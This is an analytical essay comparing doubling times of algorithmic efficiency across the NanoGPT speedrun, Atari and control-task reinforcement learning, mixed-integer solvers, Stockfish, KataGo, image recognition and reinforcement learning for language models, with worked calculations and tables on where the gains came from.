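METR classified each NanoGPT record by where its main idea came from. The first 20 mostly imported or adapted published methods, such as better ways to encode word positions. Only one introduced an invention, an optimizer called Muon. Among the later records, 33% contained inventions. Over the whole contest, METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to imported ideas, 3.0-fold to adapted ones and 1.6-fold to inventions.

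Much of the early burst therefore came from combining several years of earlier research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the contest's gains as progress since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and gets an improvement of 1.61-fold per year, a doubling time of about 17 months. That is close to the 16 months for image classifiers, and much longer than the two months at the start of the contest.

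The contest's second track, based on a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, shows more directly how existing ideas can produce fast early gains. Its baseline took 5.8 hours. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the methods from the smaller track and cut the time to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, three more months of work cut it only to 24.5 minutes, helped in part by a compiler setting that the organizers had begun to allow. A trend line through these results would show progress starting fast and then slowing, even though contributors had made most of the improvements before the first new record.

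Neither track started when its task was new. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that training to GPT-2's level became 707 times faster on the same hardware from 2019 onwards. This is probably where Cunningham and colleagues got their 700-fold figure, and if so, faster chips don't explain the gain. The speedrun accounts for 31-fold, which leaves about 23-fold for the five years before it began. Training speed therefore doubled a little less than once a year in those five years, when the task was new, and about every four and a half months during the speedrun. If the age of the task mattered most, gains should have been faster before the speedrun than during it.

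The long-run cost in dollars gives a similar average. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, while training a slightly better model cost about $73 in January 2026. He calculates that the cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold per year. Computation itself became about ten times cheaper by 2024, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Dividing that out leaves a 60-fold reduction, equivalent to the cost halving about every 14 months, although better training text accounts for some of this.

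Some of the contest's gains may also apply only to its target. Jordan expects that some of the methods won't work at larger scales. In October 2024, the small model trained between 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the original, but the same methods reduced the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters only 2.5-fold. Competition on one fixed target encourages adjustments that save time only on that target, which makes early progress look more general than it is.

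### A stall and a recovery on Atari

The best long-term data on progress in reinforcement learning are Dorner's for Atari, where sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. Progress was quick in 2015, then nearly stopped. C51 came out more than a year and a half after a version of Dueling DQN, but only slightly reduced the number of frames needed. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up most of the easy improvements in 2015 and needed a breakthrough to find more.

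C51 may have been that breakthrough, because researchers quickly improved on its approach and combined it with other methods in agents such as Rainbow. After mid-2018, most leading agents used other approaches. Progress seems to have come in a series of bursts, each following a new idea, rather than in one burst followed by a lasting slowdown.

Later results also show no clear slowdown. BBF came five and a half years after Rainbow, and its improvement over Rainbow corresponds to a doubling time of 15 to 16 months, still within Dorner's range. That is slower than the 10 or 11 months for the two easiest Atari targets, but BBF and Rainbow reached a harder score, which may explain the difference without the task's age playing any part.

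On the control tasks, sample efficiency generally doubled faster on the newer, pixel-based benchmark than on the older one, which gives the hypothesis some support. The newer benchmark also attracted more designers who were trying to save samples, and this extra attention may partly explain the faster gains. It probably isn't the full explanation, because Dorner found many more results for both kinds of task in 2019 but no matching increase in the rate of progress.

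### Solvers that kept getting faster

The main evidence against an inevitable slowdown comes from mixed-integer programming, which finds the best solution to problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. Hernandez and Brown use Bixby's 2012 comparison of solvers on 1,892 problems from universities and industry. On fixed hardware, commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, making them nearly 700,000 times faster overall.

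Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi, one of the companies whose solvers he compared, so he had a reason to show fast progress. Hernandez and Brown also know of no related field with more measured progress over the period, so this is an unusually favourable example. But the test stopped each search after 30,000 seconds. Early solvers probably hit this limit more often, which would have made them look better than they were and hidden some of the progress.

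The 700,000-fold total probably multiplies the gains between successive releases. It can't come from timing only the oldest and newest solvers on the whole set. With the time limit, the oldest could have taken at most 57 million seconds, so the newest would have had to solve all 1,892 problems in about 80 seconds. The gains between releases can stay large even if progress on each problem slows, because harder problems become solvable as the easy ones approach their minimum time. Hernandez and Brown likewise think combining problems of varying difficulty partly explains why the trend is so smooth. Average performance over many tasks can therefore improve steadily even when progress on each task is unsteady.

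The series also provides little evidence about whether there was an early burst of progress, because companies had long been interested in such problems and the easiest gains may have come before the first release in the comparison. The data were published in 2012, so they cannot show whether progress slowed afterwards.

Stockfish, another long-running program, also kept improving, and its efficiency during play doubled every 15 to 19 months on average. Erdil and colleagues describe steady improvement with small fluctuations, except for a jump seven years into the series, when the developers introduced a neural network. An idea from another field can therefore produce a project's largest gain long after the project starts.

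Image recognition is a better test of progress on a new capability, because no system had reached AlexNet's accuracy before 2012. The compute needed to match it halved every 13 months up to GoogLeNet in 2014, and about every 17 months from then until 2019. Progress therefore slowed only slightly, if at all. Hernandez and Brown think growing investment probably helped maintain the pace, as private funding for AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. In terms of the growth equation, more effort may have made up for ideas being harder to find.

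### Gains before the first success

All of these series begin after a system has reached the target. Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest gains may come earlier, while researchers are still looking for a method that can reach the target with a practical amount of compute. For example, AlexNet was the first system to reach its accuracy, so its series starts there, with an efficiency factor of 1. Scaling up an older image classifier to the same accuracy might have taken far more compute than AlexNet used, but the series doesn't include that gain.

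Hernandez and Brown argue that, far enough back, the only available method for many problems is brute-force search, which tries every possibility. Compared with brute force, the methods that first made a capability practical saved an astronomical amount of compute, far more than later work could. They suggest that new capabilities such as AlexNet, Seq2Seq and the original AlphaGo might represent efficiency gains of 100-fold or more.

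The extreme case shows that early savings can be enormous, but it doesn't show how quickly they came. A 1,000-fold saving over 30 years is a doubling time of three years, while the same saving over one year is a doubling time of five weeks. The size of the saving also depends on which older method is used for comparison. For AlphaGo, Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, which DeepMind had built for Atari. The best Go programs of the time would be a fairer comparison, and might have needed much less extra compute to match AlphaGo.

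Researchers could estimate the missing savings by fitting a scaling law to an older method and extending it to the new level of performance. Hernandez and Brown recommend this approach but warn that it sometimes gives an astronomical number with little meaning. The estimates would also be very uncertain, like any long extrapolation.

Their argument is compatible with large gains just after the first success. Efficiency might improve fastest before anyone reaches the target, more slowly in the next few years, and more slowly still after that. The published series would then miss the fastest gains in both supervised and reinforcement learning. They would understate total progress but still overstate how fast later savings would arrive.

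### New tasks or new competition?

The table compares early and later rates, where the data allow it. The later Atari rate uses a different score from the early one.

| Series | Kind of learning | Early doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | Supervised | 13 months | 17 months |
| DawnBench, dollar cost | Supervised | 6 to 7 weeks | No estimate |
| NanoGPT speedrun, training time | Supervised | 2 months | 13 months |
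| Atari, frames | Reinforcement | 10 to 18 months | 15 to 16 months |
| Mixed-integer programming | Neither | 13 months | 13 months |
| Stockfish, compute during play | Neither, apart from its network since 2020 | 15 to 19 months on average | Same average, with a jump in 2020 |

The sharpest slowdown is in supervised learning, so slowing gains don't distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning. Recent competition on a fixed target, with a stock of unused ideas to draw on, predicts rapid gains better than the task's age does. AlexNet-level image recognition was a new task but improved at an ordinary pace, while GPT-2 was five years old when its training time began to fall fastest.

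Go and Dota 2 each have only two measurements, so they can't show whether progress slowed afterwards. They are best compared with the early rates in this table rather than the long-run averages for image recognition. Go's 4-month doubling time is slower than the early rate in either supervised contest, although those contests measured dollars and training time rather than operations. Dota 2's published doubling time of 25 days is faster than both, but it becomes four and a half months if measured from the start of one run to the start of the other.

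## Do the gains come from task-specific tricks or general methods?

Most of the gains that researchers have traced to particular methods came from general methods, even in games. The Go program KataGo matched an earlier program with about 50 times less compute. General techniques account for a factor of about 3.6 and Go-specific techniques for about 2.6, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. On Atari, much of the improvement in sample efficiency came from updating agents more often. Several methods that helped game programs had first appeared in supervised learning, so the two fields' rates of progress aren't independent.

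To classify an improvement, it helps to ask whether it uses the rules, symmetries or scoring of one task, and whether it has worked on other tasks. An improvement can be task-specific by the first test and general by the second. AlphaGo Zero's use of eight rotations and reflections of each position depends on a symmetry that chess lacks, but designers of image classifiers use the same idea when they train on mirror images of photographs.

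### What the 50-fold saving compares

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 chips for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on about 27 of the same chips, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu also estimated how much compute each program used for practice games, based on the size of its networks and the number of positions they evaluated, and again found that ELF used about 50 times as much. When both programs searched equally far, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

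The saving depends heavily on which program KataGo is compared with. Compared with Leela Zero, a volunteer project that also followed AlphaZero's method, the saving was only about tenfold. Wu couldn't compare KataGo with AlphaZero itself, because that would have required thousands of chips. During training, ELF searched twice as many positions per move as AlphaZero, so it may have been less efficient.

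### KataGo's techniques

Like AlphaZero, KataGo trains one network to predict both the moves its tree search favors and the winner of the game. The search is a series of playouts, each of which adds one position to the tree of possible continuations.

The two skills need different training data. Learning to suggest moves takes deep searches, because a shallow search rarely improves on what the network already suggests. Learning to predict the winner takes many games, because each game has only one result. KataGo's solution is playout cap randomization. At first, it searched about 600 positions on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and it trained only on the turns with deep searches. The average was

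0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225

The same compute therefore produced about 2.7 times as many games as searching 600 positions every time.

Another technique improves exploration. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's suggestions so that the search tries unusual moves, but it may abandon a good move that looks bad at first. KataGo gives each unusual move that it tries a minimum number of playouts:

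minimum = √(2 × P × N)

P is the network's probability for the move after noise is added, and N is the number of playouts so far. A move with a probability of 3% gets at least 6 playouts out of 600. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo removes the extra playouts from the training data so that the network doesn't learn to suggest them.

Neither technique uses any feature of Go. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that both techniques also improved the sample efficiency of another AlphaZero-style program. But they help only programs that learn from a tree search.

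Global pooling applies more widely. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so information from one corner would otherwise take many layers to reach another. Global pooling calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and passes them to every point. Hu and colleagues introduced a similar idea in image classification in 2018. The method requires no knowledge of Go, but it may save more compute in Go than in other tasks, because a fight in one corner can depend on threats anywhere on the board.

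KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's reply, which gets more information out of each game. Facebook researchers had already used this idea in Darkforest, a Go program trained by supervised learning.

The remaining techniques do depend on Go. KataGo predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. If it loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't. Wu suggests that the general rule behind this technique is to predict the parts of an outcome as well as the whole.

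KataGo's network also receives some facts about the position that it would otherwise have to work out, such as whether a ladder, a long forced sequence of moves, will capture a group of stones. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* notes that ELF, which didn't get this information, sometimes lost games by playing ladders that didn't work.

To measure each technique's effect, Wu trained a version of KataGo without it for about two days, then calculated how much less training the full version needed to reach the same rating.

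| Technique | Compute saving | Uses features of Go? | Also used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | 1.37× | No | Another AlphaZero-style program |
| Forced playouts, removed from training data | 1.25× | No | Another AlphaZero-style program |
| Global pooling | 1.60× | No | Image classification |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× | No | Supervised Go program |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65× | Yes | Supervised Go program |
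| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× | Yes | Earlier Go programs |

### How much is left without the Go-specific part?

If the factors multiply, the two groups of techniques save

General: 1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 ≈ 3.6

Go-specific: 1.65 × 1.55 ≈ 2.6

Together, the techniques account for a saving of about 9.1-fold, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 of the 50-fold saving unexplained. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more effective when the two-day runs ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in implementation and infrastructure.

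Implementation can matter a lot. *Updates and a New Run*, from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that KataGo's second run used slightly less hardware and took just over three days to overtake the first, which had lasted a week. Fixing some major bugs and making minor optimizations had together more than doubled the speed of learning.

Another possible cause is that KataGo started with a small network and enlarged it three times. By Wu's rough formula, the final network needed about 24 times as much compute per position as the first. Leela Zero had also grown its network in stages, and KataGo's reduction in compute relative to Leela Zero was close to the 9.1-fold reduction that the six techniques explain. The match may be a coincidence, because Leela Zero's compute is hard to estimate and Leela Zero trained partly on games from ELF's networks.

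A forecaster applying KataGo's progress to other tasks has to decide how much of it to count. The table spreads each saving over the 18 months from the December 2017 AlphaZero preprint, whose method ELF reproduced, to KataGo's main run in June 2019.

| Part counted | Saving | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50× | 3.2 months |
| Everything except the Go-specific techniques | 20× | 4.2 months |
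| Only the four general techniques | 3.6× | 10 months |
| Only global pooling and predicting replies, which need no tree search | 2.1× | 17 months |

Removing the Go-specific techniques lengthens the doubling time by only a month, so they aren't the main reason for the fast rate. The source of the unexplained part of the gains matters much more. If it came from general improvements, Go still progressed much faster than image recognition, but if it came from inefficiencies in ELF, the general techniques improved efficiency at an ordinary pace.

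AlphaZero's eightfold saving over AlphaGo Zero is also unlikely to have come from Go-specific techniques, because DeepMind had removed some of them.

### What drove progress on Atari and control tasks?

Dorner found that almost all the gains in sample efficiency came from off-policy algorithms, which can reuse experience that an earlier version of the agent collected. Better exploration methods also helped, such as adding adjustable noise to the network or rewarding the agent for varied behaviour.

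Many of these agents also have a second value network, which corrects for overestimation. An agent estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The higher estimate is 12 three times out of four, so on average it is 11. If one network picks the action and another, with independent errors, estimates its value, the average estimate is 10.

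This fix is specific to reinforcement learning, but a more general one can work better. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained more than 60 kinds of agent on 14 simulated control tasks. They tested a common version of the fix, which uses the lower of two networks' estimates. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and is standard in language models, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Agents with general fixes like this often did better without the second network.

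General methods didn't work equally well on all tasks, though. Layer normalization was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did very poorly on a set of robot-arm tasks, where a different kind of normalization worked better. Nauman and colleagues warn that many earlier methods had been tested on only one set of tasks, which makes it hard to know how general they are.

Auxiliary objectives, which train the network on something besides reward, helped most when agents learned from pixels. One such objective trains the network to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same image. Learned models of the environment, which let an agent practise in simulation, were important on the control tasks. Their contribution on Atari is less clear because the agents that used them also updated their networks much more often.

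### Rainbow with more frequent updates

The agent SimPLe learns to simulate an Atari game and practises in the simulation for 800,000 steps after every 6,400 real ones. Its designers compared it with a version of Rainbow they had tuned for small amounts of data. But *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) explains that they tried only six combinations of two settings, all on Pong. They didn't vary how often Rainbow updated its network.

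In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), Kielak increased Rainbow's updates from one every four steps to eight every step and adjusted a few related settings. With 100,000 steps per game, this agent beat the SimPLe team's version of Rainbow in all 26 games and SimPLe itself in 13. It trained in less than a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), another retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 steps and scored about 25% higher after 100,000.

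Kielak found the same problem with Episodic Backward Update, a method that passes rewards back through a whole episode at once. It had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but in only 14 when DQN updated its network after every step.

Dorner's tenfold estimate for retuned Rainbow comes from these results. Other changes helped when more data was available. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, made several changes to Rainbow and came close to the original's median score with one-twentieth of the data. Rainbow was four years old by then, so data efficiency had doubled about every 11 months, near the fast end of Dorner's range for Atari.

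Tuning is hard to classify as general or task-specific. Updating more often doesn't rely on the features of any particular game, but the best settings for one task often don't work on another. Repeated tuning also has diminishing returns, and Dorner warns that progress could slow significantly if tuning contributed more to past progress than new ideas did.

### What drove progress in image recognition?

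Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold saving at AlexNet's accuracy to five improvements and describe all five as "relatively task-agnostic":

- Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using averages over a batch of images. It reduced the compute needed to reach the accuracy of Inception, another image classifier, by a factor of 14.
- Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections between layers. Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least the 4.3-fold saving of GoogLeNet.
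- Better sizing means choosing a network no larger than the target requires. Shrinking ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's accuracy saved 2.1-fold.
- Automated architecture search produced EfficientNet, which saved 1.8-fold over ShuffleNet.
- Residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, which makes deep networks easier to train. Hernandez and Brown give no separate factor for them.

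None of these methods is specific to ImageNet. However, Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations and otherwise relied partly on explanations from each network's designers, who had a reason to emphasize what was new. They also acknowledge that these methods might save little compute on very different tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning.

### Why the factors don't simply multiply

Multiplying the four available factors for image recognition gives

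14 × 4.3 × 2.1 × 1.8 ≈ 228

That is about five times the measured 44-fold saving. The factors come from different networks and accuracy levels, and some of the improvements probably overlap. For example, if sparsity accounts for a factor of 4.3 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold saving, batch normalization and residual connections together account for only a factor of 5.8, although batch normalization alone gave a 14-fold saving elsewhere.

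Language models have the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues measured each compute saving separately. Multiplying those savings together predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an older LSTM, but it actually needed 7.9 times less.

One reason is that improvements can depend on each other. Suppose a system needs 100 units of compute without improvements A and B, 90 with either one, and 50 with both. Removing either improvement from the finished system increases the compute from 50 to 90, a factor of 1.8. Multiplying the two factors gives an estimated saving of 3.2-fold, but the actual saving is twofold. Adding each improvement separately to the original system underestimates the saving, because each one gives a factor of about 1.1, for an estimated total of 1.2-fold.

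Gundlach and colleagues give a real example of this dependence. The Adam optimizer makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

Wu also measured KataGo's factors by removing one component at a time from the finished system, so their product may be too high for the same reason. If KataGo's techniques overlapped as much as the language model components did on a logarithmic scale, the combined saving from all six would be about 4.4-fold instead of 9.1-fold, and the saving from the general ones would be about 2.3-fold instead of 3.6-fold. This is only illustrative, because techniques in Go may overlap more or less than those in language models. The adjustment also lowers the estimate, whereas Wu gives a reason to think 9.1 is too low.

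### Which field should get the credit?

Residual connections came from image recognition in 2015, and DeepMind used them in AlphaGo Zero two years later. KataGo's global pooling also resembles a method from image recognition. Nauman and colleagues tested control agents that used layer normalization and weight decay, both of which came from supervised learning.

Policy-gradient methods moved in the opposite direction. They directly adjust an agent's probability of taking each action, raising it if the action led to more reward than expected. The best-known one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in each update. OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, and SimPLe used it on Atari. Developers later used PPO to train language models to give answers that people prefer.

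If each method were credited to the field where it first appeared, most of KataGo's explained saving would belong to supervised learning, including the part that depends on Go. Only the two search techniques, which together give a 1.7-fold saving, clearly came from research on self-play. The other four methods, which together give a 5.3-fold saving, had precedents in image classification or in programs that learned Go from human games.

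The better accounting depends on the purpose. To measure how quickly the compute needed to train a Go program falls, it makes sense to count every method that reduced it, including methods from other fields. To estimate how many useful ideas a given amount of research produces, a forecaster should count each idea only once, in the field whose research produced it. Otherwise, they would count residual connections twice, once in image recognition and again in Go.

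Shared methods also make the comparison between reinforcement and supervised learning less informative. If both fields adopt the same improvements, their efficiency can rise at similar rates even if one of them produces few ideas of its own. A field that has fallen behind can improve very quickly for a while by adopting methods from the other.

Borrowing a method still takes work, so the field that adopts it deserves some of the credit. Layer normalization was introduced in 2016, but in 2024 Nauman and colleagues were still working out which control tasks it helped with.

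## How fast is reinforcement learning for language models improving?

No one seems to have published a multi-year doubling time for the efficiency of reinforcement learning on language models, and the comparisons so far lack the numbers to calculate one. Epoch AI has estimated that the switch to models that reason at length helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but that gain happened once and came partly from longer answers. In the main comparison of training methods, the methods level off at different scores, so the compute a better method saves depends heavily on the target score.

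### Training a model that is already competent

Reinforcement learning starts after a language model has finished learning from text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a maths problem, or carries out a series of actions, such as editing code and running tests. A checking program then scores each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one. If no program can do this, a second model trained on human judgements scores the attempts. The algorithm then adjusts the first model's parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely.

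A common method is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. It compares each attempt with the others on the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore requires problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

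AlphaZero started from random play and could generate unlimited new games by playing against itself. A language model starts with a lot of knowledge, but someone has to write its problems and ways to check the answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) took most of their problems from a set of 53,000 and increased training compute by repeating them. Startups now build such training tasks, and a January 2026 guide listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* draws on interviews with 18 people at these startups and at AI laboratories.

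Generating attempts uses most of the hardware, as it did for AlphaZero. In a typical run, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of 80 chips to write answers and 16 to update the model.

Reinforcement learning compute doesn't include the compute used to train the starting model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which was only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A better starting model can look like a better learning algorithm. Khatri and colleagues trained two models with the same recipe, and the larger one overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

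### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing how the choice of training method affects the return on compute. They measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 maths problems that they had kept out of training. Their curve for the pass rate R after compute C is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For their own recipe, ScaleRL, the ceiling was 0.61, B was 1.92 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. By this curve, 90% of the possible gain takes

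2,542 × 9^(1 / 1.92) ≈ 8,000 GPU-hours

Reaching 99% takes about 28,000.

In their largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same data predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%.

Predictions may be less reliable in other settings. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show mathematically that part of a training run can follow either an S-shaped curve or a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They also found that how accurately they could forecast later training depended on the training problems and the subject of the test. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model and one set of tasks.

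Some of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

| Change | Ceiling | C_mid, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Longer limit on answers (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.61 to 0.645 | 2,542 to 11,272 |
| Larger batches (768 to 2,048) | 0.61 to 0.645 | 2,542 to 10,909 |
| Larger model | 0.61 to 0.71 | 2,542 to 4,242 |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer, tested on an early recipe | 0.52 to 0.61 | – |

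Replacing the loss function from the DAPO recipe with the newer CISPO loss also raised the early recipe's ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale rewards and whether to penalize long answers, mainly changed the speed.

Gains in ceiling and gains in speed are hard to separate. Khatri and colleagues say that letting chips keep generating answers while the model updates mainly improves speed, but in an appendix they say it also raises the ceiling. When they reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, every ceiling stayed within their error margin of 0.02. Even the more precise arithmetic hardly mattered for the smaller model, although it still helped the larger one. The improvements overlap, as they do in image recognition and language model pretraining.

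Individual gains in speed could also be small. In the finished recipe, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. If C_mid was the same for both, DAPO needed about 1.16 times as much compute as CISPO to reach 90% of the possible gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a similar saving, 1.17-fold, from a newer activation function in Transformers.

### Why the recipes don't give a doubling time

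The closest thing to a comparison of training recipes over time is Khatri and colleagues' test of ScaleRL against the methods behind DeepSeek's R1, Qwen2.5, Magistral and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest performance ceiling, and the DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The improvement can't be expressed as a single compute saving, because no amount of compute can take an older recipe above its ceiling.

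Below that ceiling, the saving changes with the target. If two recipes have the same B and C_mid but different ceilings, the curve implies

saving = ((A_new − R) / (A_old − R))^(1 / B)

The table applies this to ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61, the values before and after the change in precision, with B set to 1.9 and an assumed gap of nine months between recipes, roughly the time between R1 and ScaleRL. The doubling times are only illustrative, because real recipes also differ in B and C_mid.

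| Target pass rate | Compute saving | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.3× | 21 months |
| 0.50 | 2.5× | 7 months |
| 0.51 | 3.4× | 5 months |
| 0.55 | Undefined | Undefined |

The same two recipes could therefore suggest progress slower than in image recognition or nearly as fast as in Go. To calculate even a short-term rate, researchers would need to train the same starting model on the same problems using two recipes with known release dates, choose a pass rate that both can reach, and report how much compute each needed to reach it. Repeating the comparison at several pass rates would show how much the rate of progress depends on the level of performance. A multi-year rate would require more recipes, and the first widely used reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, only came out in late 2024.

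Old recipes would also need fair tuning. Khatri and colleagues found that one setting in DAPO, which limits how far each update can raise a token's probability, changes the performance ceiling. A poor value would make DAPO look much worse than it is, just as poor tuning once did for Rainbow on Atari. Khatri and colleagues did give the DAPO recipe larger batches than ScaleRL, which they think may have helped DAPO.

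Compute was measured in GPU-hours, which also fall when chips spend less time idle, so a rate based on GPU-hours wouldn't be directly comparable with the 16-month doubling time for image classifiers.

### The tenfold gain from reasoning

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) instead estimates how much extra pretraining would have improved a model as much as learning to reason did. It fits an S-shaped curve to the test scores of several OpenAI models to predict a model's score from its pretraining compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divides that by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

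On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the result was about ninefold. Across three science and maths tests and several pairs of models, the central estimate was tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

Part of the gain came from writing longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which allowed Epoch AI to separate the two effects. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so each accounts for a factor of roughly

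√10 ≈ 3.2

Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers by 10 to 20. Even without it, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the training share probably also includes some benefit from longer answers. A developer who counted the compute used to run the model would find a much smaller saving, or none if the model had enough users.

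Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The estimate may also be too low. Newer models on the fitted curve had better pretraining algorithms as well as more compute, but the fit attributes the gains from both to compute, so it understates how much extra compute GPT-4o would have needed with its own algorithms.

The gain varied by subject. With the largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on a maths competition as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning seemed to help little with creative writing or guessing where a photo was taken. Maths and programming answers are easier to check, which gives training a clearer signal.

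The tenfold gain doesn't show how quickly reasoning training itself became more efficient, because it compares a model with reasoning training to one without it. GPT-4o came out about four months before the first version of o1, so treating the gain as a rate would give a misleading doubling time of five weeks. The catch-up rate of about 60-fold a year from MIRI may have a related problem. Later models are more likely to have reasoning training, so some of their apparent saving in training compute may come from using more compute to answer.

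The measured gain also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 maths problems. Training usually raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. For a user who can check that many answers, the compute-equivalent gain would be less than one.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate even when the model gets many attempts at each problem. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues argue that training mainly changes how often a model uses each strategy, and that it can make a rare but useful strategy either more or less common. About 13% of the trained Qwen model's answers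 used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 answers from the original model, though a larger sample might have included it.

### The case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that adding reinforcement learning compute is an inefficient way to improve language models. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on AIME, a maths competition. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in compute used to answer questions raised it from about 20% to 80%.

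The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, supports this estimate. It shows a rise from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. He takes each step to be equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in compute during use, and therefore to a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

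The million-fold figure is sensitive to error because it comes from squaring an uncertain estimate. Ord cites Jones for the trade-off between compute spent on training and compute spent on use. But Jones found that in Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute was worth a 15-fold increase in compute during play. At that rate, a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth only a 225-fold increase during play, and squaring that gives about 50,000 instead of a million.

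Ord accepts that reinforcement learning had been good value, because developers had started with so little of it. He estimates that they had already increased it about a million-fold by October 2025 while at most doubling total training costs. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, however, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

He expected cheap growth to end after about one more tenfold increase.

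One reader of a forum version of the essay *How well does RL scale?* objected that extra compute during use eventually stops helping, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. A model trained without it might therefore never match a reasoning model, however long its reasoning. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning useful, but said developers then have to pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model.

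Another reader challenged his explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had noted that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. A constant disadvantage shifts the curve to the right without making it flatter, so it can't explain the slope. The reader guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take between

100^1.5 = 1,000 and 100^2 = 10,000

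times more reinforcement learning, not a million.

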